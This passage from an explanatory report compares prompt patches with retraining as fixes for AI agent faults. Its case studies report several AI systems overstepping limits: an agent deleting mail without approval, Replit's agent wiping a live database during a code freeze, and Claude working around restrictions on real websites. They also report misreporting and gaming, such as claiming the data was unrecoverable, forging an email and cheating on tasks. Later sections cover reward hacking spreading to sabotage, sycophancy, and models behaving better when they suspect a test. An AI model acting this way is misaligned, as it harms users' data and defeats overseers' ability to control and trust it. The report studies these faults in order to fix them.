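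Losing the first instruction would not explain why the later ones failed, because those were new. The screenshot fits two plausible explanations. The harness may have held the messages until the agent finished its current run, or the model may have received them and carried on. Rewording the message could help only in the second case. An operator can find out which applies by starting a harmless long task and sending "stop" from the same phone. It also helps to find the harness's own stop command, which ends the run whether or not the model follows instructions.

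Afterwards Yue asked the agent if it remembered the instruction to wait for approval. It answered that it did and that it had violated the rule. This answer doesn't rule out Yue's diagnosis that the rule had been lost in a summary, because it came from a new model call with a different context, and a model has no separate recollection of what an earlier call contained. Yue's question restated the rule, and the model could have agreed on that basis alone, especially since accusing a model of breaking a rule encourages it to apologize. The agent might also have found the original message in a saved log.

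Yue's explanation is still the more likely one, but checking it would require the compaction summary. Even if the summary contained the rule, some doubt would remain, because Wang and colleagues' agent sometimes deleted emails when its summary had kept the rule.

The agent then wrote a stricter version of the rule to its memory file, requiring it to show a plan and get explicit approval before acting. The rule should last longer there than in a message, provided that the harness reloads the file. No published follow-up shows whether the new rule held on another inbox of that size. The small inbox was a poor test of the first rule, and would be of the second, because it never triggered compaction.

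### A code freeze at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with the coding agent from Replit, an online programming service. After the agent made unwanted changes, Lemkin declared a code freeze, forbidding it to change anything without permission. During the freeze, the agent ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it.

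Lemkin had given the instruction in the conversation, more than once by his account. When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked and ignored the freeze. That explanation has the same weakness as the one Yue received. Neither Lemkin nor Replit published the model's full input at the time of the deletion, so it isn't certain that the rule was in the context. Lemkin restated the freeze after the deletion and reported that the agent soon broke it again. This second violation is stronger evidence of poor compliance, because there was so little time for the rule to be lost from the context.

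Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded with changes to the service rather than a better-worded freeze instruction. He announced that Replit would automatically separate the development database from the live one, which makes it much harder for the agent to damage live data. He also said Replit was working on a mode in which the agent can discuss and plan but cannot change code, which would let users enforce a freeze with a setting instead of asking the agent to comply.

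### From instructions to limits on access

In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, although it judged the impact to be minimal. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reports that in most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

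A longer list of forbidden routes is a poor fix for an agent that looks for another route when it meets an obstacle. Cutting its internet connection also blocks routes that nobody thought to list, but an evaluation that depends on the live web then has to stop or use a simulated one. AI Village could not have cut the connection, because its purpose is to see what agents do in the real world.

The case for a limit depends mostly on how much harm a single violation does and how many chances the agent gets. An agent that breaks a rule on one in every 1,000 occasions, and has 1,000 occasions a month, will break it about once a month. That may be tolerable if the result is an unwanted thank-you note, for which the operator can apologise, but not if the rule protects a live database. A test of a few dozen runs would not reliably reveal a rate that low.

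A limit also has to be one that software can check. Software can easily enforce "Mail only addresses at this company", but "Contact a stranger only if the message is worth their time" requires judgement, so the Village's operators gave that decision to a person. The table shows what the limits in these cases cover and what only the written instructions cover.

| Case | Limit added after the fault | What still depends on instructions |
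|---|---|---|
| AI Village | None that blocks a message; the agent can request approval | Whether the agent asks, and whether it accepts a refusal |
| Replit | Separate development and live databases | What the agent does to the development copy during a freeze |
| Anthropic's evaluations | No live internet access | Conduct inside the test environment |
| Yue's inbox | None reported | Whether the agent waits before deleting anything |

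Every row has an entry in the last column. Willison's point about webmail applies wherever an agent has a general-purpose tool, such as a browser or a command line, that can do what the blocked tool did. Removing the general-purpose tool as well would prevent this, but the agent often couldn't then do the work the operator wanted done.

Instructions also help a limit to work. Suppose the operator of the meeting agent uses a quarantine like Google's to hold all mail to outside addresses until a colleague has reviewed it. If a supplier doesn't reply, an agent that has not been told about the quarantine may send the message three more times or try another way to reach them. The operator should therefore add a line to the system prompt: "Mail to outside addresses waits for approval, which can take a day. Do not resend it or use another channel." If the agent ignores that line, the quarantine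 will still catch the extra emails, but not a message sent through a web form.

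## Prompt patches compared with retraining

Retraining changes the model's weights, so the new behaviour doesn't depend on text in the context. Developers' reports are the best source for comparing retraining with prompt patches, because developers, unlike most operators, can use either method and often use both. But most of these reports compare a released model with its successor, which differs in size, data and much else besides the correction.

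### The same prohibition on two models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave to a small group of partners in April, describes two tests of how often agents cheat on tasks they can't complete honestly. In the first, the agent worked on impossible coding problems, either with no extra instructions or with a prompt that openly discouraged cheating. In the second, it used a graphical desktop for tasks such as forwarding an email that didn't exist. It should have told the user about the problem, but it sometimes forwarded a fake email it had written. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, according to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the card.

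| Model | Coding, no added prompt | Coding, prompt against cheating | Desktop, neutral prompt | Desktop, prompt against cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 3.8% |

On the coding problems, adding the prompt to Opus 4.6 lowered the cheating rate by 7.5 points, as did switching to the newer Mythos Preview without the prompt. Doing both lowered it by 25 points. The prompt removed a sixth of the cheating in Opus 4.6 and nearly half in Mythos Preview. Training may therefore make patches work better, which fits Guo and colleagues' finding that models can learn to rank instructions.

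All four coding rates are multiples of 2.5%, so the samples may have been as small as 40 runs. With samples that small, even the drop from 37.5% to 20.0% could be due to chance. Chance could also explain why Opus 4.6 cheated more on the desktop when the prompt discouraged it. Still, an operator shouldn't assume that a prompt line that worked on one model will have any effect on another.

Anthropic also scored three models on more than 100 ordinary coding tasks, with and without a system prompt telling the agent to stop and ask if anything was unclear and to get approval before running anything destructive. Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum for following instructions either way, so the prompt could improve that score only slightly. The prompt still improved safety, and with it the model almost always avoided irreversible operations. A new model can therefore make one instruction in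 a patch redundant while another remains useful.

None of this isolates the effect of training against cheating. Anthropic credits the improvement across its wider safety tests partly to changes in training and partly to the newer model being more capable. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic also found that the model gained access it hadn't been given in about 0.2% of episodes, for example by recovering information deliberately hidden as part of the task. Anthropic notes that prompts asking models to avoid this were "not always effective".

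### A prompt that made up for a worse model

The clearest recent case of a developer patching the prompt first is from June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model and Claude Mythos 5 compares how models behave without a system prompt and with the one Anthropic uses on claude.ai, its chat service. In these tests, another model plays a user over several turns, and a conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. The table gives the percentage of conversations that passed.

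| Model | Self-harm, no system prompt | Self-harm, claude.ai prompt | Child safety, no system prompt | Child safety, claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74 | 82 | 92 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 | 85 | 89 | 96 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58 | 96 | 88 | 96 |

In conversations about suicide and self-harm, the newest model did worst without the prompt and best with it. The decline across models is uncertain, because the margins of error are as wide as 14 points, but the gain from Fable 5's prompt is far larger than its margin. So retraining seems to have made this behaviour worse as a side effect, and a few added instructions more than made up for it.

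Before the release, Anthropic's reviewers found that the model suggested substitutes for self-harm that clinicians dispute, gave users diagnostic labels they had not mentioned, and sometimes supported a user's wish to avoid professional help. After the company updated the prompt, the first two faults became less common and the third partly improved. The update had less effect on a fourth fault, agreeing that self-harm is an effective way of coping, and Anthropic is considering addressing it in training.

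The company doesn't explain the difference. It may arise because a diagnostic label is a distinct act that a rule can name, while agreement can run through a whole sympathetic reply. An operator could run into the same problem with the meeting agent. A prompt may be less effective at controlling the agent's manner, as in "Do not be pushy with colleagues", than at preventing a specific act, as in "Do not email anyone outside the company".

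The prompt also made Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests, 0.49% with it compared with 0.01% without it. Sonnet 4.6 did worse on child safety with its claude.ai prompt than without one. That prompt covers many subjects, so the drop can't be attributed to any one instruction, but it shows why an operator should test a patch on more than the fault it is meant to fix.

The patch also reached only claude.ai. Businesses that build on Anthropic's models through its API don't get the claude.ai prompt, and Anthropic encourages them to add comparable safeguards themselves. For example, the prompt directs people with eating disorders to a working helpline, but without it the model may still name one that has closed.

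The 96% comes from chat conversations rather than long agent sessions with tools, so it measures how well the prompt worked while it was in the model's context and doesn't show how well it would work after hundreds of steps.

### GPT-4o and the antidote

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI first responded by changing the system prompt. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that the company had launched the update with a system message that had unintended effects, but had "found an antidote" (Willison, 2025). A user extracted the system prompt from before and after the fix, and the earlier version told the model to adapt to the user over the course of the conversation.

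OpenAI began restoring the earlier model on 28 April. The Decoder (2025) reports that free users had it by 29 April and that paying users were due to get it later that day. The prompt fix and the rollback came so close together that nobody outside OpenAI can tell how well the prompt fix would have worked alone. OpenAI may not have known either. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company's admission that it had no deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy, so it had no score for judging either fix.

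The fault seems to have come from both the system message and training. McLaughlin blamed the system message, while OpenAI, in The Decoder's summary, said that training had given too much weight to users' immediate thumbs-up ratings. Removing a bad instruction can't undo what a model has learned from such ratings, which is a good reason to restore the old weights as well. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced further work on training and system prompts.

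The case also shows that a developer can quickly undo a change to the weights if it still has the old ones. OpenAI did so in days. But restoring an old model also discards the update's other improvements. Operators can sometimes go back too, since a developer may keep an earlier version available to them for a while.

### Grok's temporary instruction

xAI, the developer of Grok, had two prompt problems in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported on 8 July that new instructions told Grok to assume that some media information is biased, and that users thought its answers had moved to the right. The evidence is users' impressions and not a before-and-after test. If they were right, a line about how to treat sources had changed the model's political answers much more widely.

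The other problem was that Grok 4, released that month, often looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering questions on sensitive subjects, although nothing in its prompt told it to. xAI explained that when someone asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could match the company. When asked for its surname, it searched the web and picked up a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), xAI said it had "tweaked the prompts" to mitigate both behaviors and would keep monitoring them.

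One of the new instructions told Grok not to form its preferences from its developers' public statements. As quoted in The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025), it added that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works." xAI therefore treated the prompt as a stopgap from the start, which is reasonable for a habit that comes from how the model reasons. But xAI published no figures on how often Grok still searched for Musk's views afterwards, so the case is evidence of what xAI expected from the patch, not of how long it worked.

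### The life of a fix in Claude's prompt

Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its chat service, with an archive going back to July 2024 (Willison, 2026, *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*), so outsiders can follow a patch from one model to the next. The Claude 3.7 prompt included short fixes for well-known mistakes, such as an instruction to count letters step by step. The Claude 4 prompt omitted these fixes, and the newer model could still count the r's in "strawberry". The Claude 4 prompt also added an instruction never to open a reply by calling the user's question great or fascinating. OpenAI's trouble with flattery in GPT-4o had happened only weeks before, probably too late for Anthropic to train against the same fault.

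In Claude Code, too, some fixes removed from the system prompt appear to have moved into the model. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) compares the coding agent's prompt before and after its September 2025 update, which came with a new model. The prompt shrank from 188 lines to 169, with 26 lines removed and 7 added.

A company may delete a line from a prompt because training has replaced it, because the line never worked, or because it took up space, so a deletion alone doesn't show that training fixed the fault. Nobody outside Anthropic counted how often each fault occurred before and after Anthropic deleted the line meant to fix it.

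If the usual reading is right, Anthropic expects many of its own patches to last only until the next model. Other operators can't count on a new model to make their patches unnecessary. Anthropic might train Claude to stop flattering people, because every customer benefits, but it won't train Claude to follow one company's ban on outside email, so that company needs its patch for as long as the ban is in force.

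Prompts can also inform a model about events that happened after its training data ended. Retraining it every time the news changed would make no sense. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. This happened after Claude Opus 5's training data ended, so its system prompt, which Willison quotes, mentions the suspension and the restored access.

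### Training a prompt into the weights

A developer can also replace a prompt through context distillation, which uses the prompt to train a model to behave the same way without it. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) traces the method to work by Askell and colleagues in 2021. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) explains that the same model serves as both a "teacher," with the prompt in its context, and a "student," without it. Training changes only the student.

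In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), the teacher answers a set of tasks with detailed instructions in its prompt, and training teaches the student to give the same answers from a shorter prompt. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student writes the response instead, without the instructions. The teacher then processes that response with the instructions in its prompt, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at each token. The student therefore trains on situations that its own behaviour leads to, including ones the teacher would have avoided. This is an advantage for agents because they make some of their worst mistakes after an earlier mistake.

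Training reduces the KL divergence D, the measure that Dongre and colleagues used for drift, with the student in place of the tested model and the teacher in place of the reference. Suppose the meeting agent has two possible next steps, which are emailing a supplier and telling the organiser that it can't. With the email rule in view, the teacher gives the email a probability of 0.05. Without the rule, the student gives it 0.60. Then

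D = 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.05) + 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.95) ≈ 1.49 − 0.35 = 1.14.

If training lowers the student's probability of emailing to 0.10, D falls to about 0.02. D reaches zero at a probability of 0.05, when the student behaves exactly like the teacher.

The student learns the teacher's failures too, so if the model mostly ignores a rule in its prompt, distilling that prompt will mostly teach it to ignore the rule. In the formula at the start, distillation makes retention irrelevant, and the violation rate becomes at best 1 − c, where c is the teacher's compliance. A developer can improve the teacher by placing the rule where it works best, which in Wang and colleagues' experiment was just before the question.

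The choice of practice tasks matters as much. *Doc-to-LoRA* describes training on many requests as more robust than training on a single one. A student model that practises only with messages to journalists may learn nothing about calendar invitations to suppliers, and a narrowly worded prompt patch leaves the same gap.

Ordinary distillation is slow because each new prompt needs its own round of training. *Encode Once, Answer Many* and *Doc-to-LoRA* present methods for avoiding this by learning in advance how to turn context directly into something the model can use. The methods are mainly meant to let a model answer questions about a document without rereading it. If they also worked for rules of conduct, an operator running its own copy of a model might install a rule almost as fast as typing it into a prompt. But it is easier for a model to know what a policy says than to follow it under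 pressure, and the earlier experiments showed large gaps between the two.

### When the old prompt comes back

*When Context Returns* (2026) reports that putting the original prompt back often makes a distilled model worse, even on problems it already solves without the prompt. An operator could easily do this by accident when upgrading to a model that has learned a behaviour, by keeping the prompt line that used to produce it.

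The paper's remedy adds a penalty during training whenever the student's answers with and without the prompt differ. The penalty reduced the harm from restoring the prompt in 12 of 14 combinations of model and subject. The tests measured accuracy, using material such as system prompts and task hints, so they don't show that repeating a ban on email would make an agent send more of it. The results are still a reason to try a new model without the old fixes before copying over the whole prompt.

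Putting a line back in the prompt can do harm even if the line is short, correct and consistent with everything the model has learned, because the student model was trained without it. This problem is separate from having too many rules.

### What operators gain and lose

| | Patch in the prompt | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes to write, though a running agent may need a restart | Often waits for the next model |
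| Reach | The agents or products that receive the text | Every product that uses the new weights |
| Context reset | Survives only if the harness keeps or reloads it | Survives |
| Change of model | Text carries over, but may work differently | New model needs the training too |
| Side effects | Can affect other answers or increase refusals | Can affect behaviour far from the original fault |
| Reversal | Delete the text and any copies in the agent's notes | Restore old weights or train again |
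| Who can do it | The operator | The developer, or an operator with access to fine-tuning |

The strongest argument for retraining is that its effects survive context resets. In Chen's experiment, compaction weakened trained norms far less than company rules. But a rule also survives compaction if it is in a system prompt that the harness preserves, so an operator can get much of this benefit without retraining. Retraining adds most when the operator can't control the context, or when the agent ignores a rule that is already there.

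Prompt patches have the advantage over retraining when the model changes. An operator who replaces the model can copy the email rule into the new prompt in a minute. If the operator had trained the old model to follow the rule, the new one would need the same training. Developers now release models so often that operators could have to repeat this training regularly. The copied rule may not work on the new model, as the desktop test with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview suggests, but the operator can test it the same day.

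Some operators can retrain a model they don't own. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned two of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models and two open Qwen models on a little over a thousand examples. Writing a thousand good examples of what counts as an outside email is much more work than writing one sentence in a prompt, and the operator then has to check that retraining hasn't changed anything else.

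Retraining is also better suited to lasting rules, such as "Never destroy data without a backup", than to rules that depend on who the company's current suppliers are. If a rule against contacting outsiders is in the prompt and the company hires an outside firm next month, the operator can add an exception for that firm. An agent trained never to contact outsiders may hesitate even when the new prompt allows it, as the coding agents did when an operator's rule required less privacy than they had learned to protect.

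### Training that fixes the test and not the task

Retraining can fail the way a narrow patch does, by correcting behaviour only in situations like those it covered. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model in coding environments where it learned to cheat. The model also began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting sabotage when used in Claude Code. Anthropic then applied standard safety training based on human preferences, using prompts that resembled ordinary chats. According to the paper's abstract, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the model then behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

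A fault that depends on the setting is worse than an obvious failure because, as The Decoder points out, it is hard to notice when the model acts normally in everyday conversation. A developer who checked only chats would have wrongly announced a fix. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the cheating.

Another effective remedy was a prompt used during training, in which Anthropic told the model that cheating was acceptable in that environment. The model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer spread into sabotage and other misconduct. By contrast, strict prompts against cheating made sabotage and lying more likely, The Decoder reports. A plausible explanation is that a model told not to cheat and then rewarded for cheating learns to disobey, while a model given permission learns only to cheat in that environment.

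This is no reason for an operator to drop the ban on outside email. The effect comes from rewarding a model during training for breaking an instruction. A deployed agent's weights don't change, and in the system card's coding tests there was less cheating when the prompt included an instruction against it. The risk arises later, if someone fine-tunes a model on logs in which the agent broke the rule and still got credit for finishing the task. The meeting agent's old records contain many such cases, since emailing suppliers did get meetings arranged.

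### Side effects far from the fault

Taylor and colleagues trained models on examples of a model exploiting flaws in how its work would be graded. The tasks were harmless and low-stakes, such as writing a poem or a simple function, but they found that learning to cheat on them generalised to misaligned behaviour elsewhere.

The developers of the models in that experiment had already trained them, so the result is also evidence about how long trained behaviour lasts. Weights don't change during a session, but the next round of training can change them. A business that fine-tunes a model on its own records to make it better at scheduling could weaken a safeguard that none of those records mention. The operator should rerun the tests for old faults after any fine-tuning, even if the new training was unrelated to those faults.

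Training on text that only describes a fault can also change how often a model shows it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues), researchers at Anthropic trained models on documents that discussed Claude's supposed tendency to cheat but contained no examples of it. The models then cheated more or less often, depending on what the documents claimed. Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary. If the result holds, a developer who adds incident reports to the training data so that a model will learn from past mistakes might instead teach it that such mistakes are typical.

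Training can also create faults. A badly written prompt can mislead an agent, but training can reward the agent thousands of times for the wrong behavior. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* rewarded models for high scores in four games with loopholes, such as one in which the model evaluated its own work. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

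### Partial fixes between generations

Even deliberate retraining seldom removes a fault completely. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, Anthropic investigated why and tested newer models in a simulation of the worst incident. The newer models took harmful actions substantially less often, but still at rates the company found concerning. One fault it traced was a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing the task. More alignment training reduced this tendency on a test kept separate from the training, which is better evidence than a comparison between two releases. Anthropic found no single cause of the original fault.

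The researchers also changed what the models could read. Claude Opus 4.7 became much less likely to proceed when they added signs that nobody had authorised its actions. Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on when they made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The changes differed, so this isn't a strict comparison, but it suggests that an operator's clarification can stop one model and have little effect on a more capable one.

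A newer model may also be worse at recovering from a bad history. Outside testers placed Anthropic's Claude models partway through a task in which the agent had already begun to undermine a piece of safety research. An early version of Mythos Preview actively continued in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. None of the testers' unprompted runs produced such behaviour. Mythos Preview did better than its predecessors on most tests of conduct but was more likely to continue misconduct that someone else had started. If an operator upgrades the model in the middle of a faulty session, it is therefore safer to start the new model with a clean context, as in the case of the inherited trading histories.

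### Knowing when it is a test

A retrained model may also do well because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found signs that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. In the later system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that awareness of being graded increased during training and was lower in deployment settings. Such a model could learn to behave well when it seems to be graded, and its pre-release scores would then overstate how well the retraining worked.

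The same doubt applies when an operator tests a patch in an artificial situation, since an email to "test-journalist@example.com" is easy to recognise as a test. The agent's own logs provide more realistic tests. Anthropic replayed a week of its staff's real requests to coding agents before letting Mythos Preview work inside the company, and an operator can do a smaller version of this. To test the email rule, the operator can have the new model take over past sessions just before the agent wrote to an outsider, both with and without the rule in its system prompt, using copies of the tools that can't send anything. If the model emails outsiders in neither case, the new training may have made the patch unnecessary. If it emails them only without the rule, the patch is still needed.
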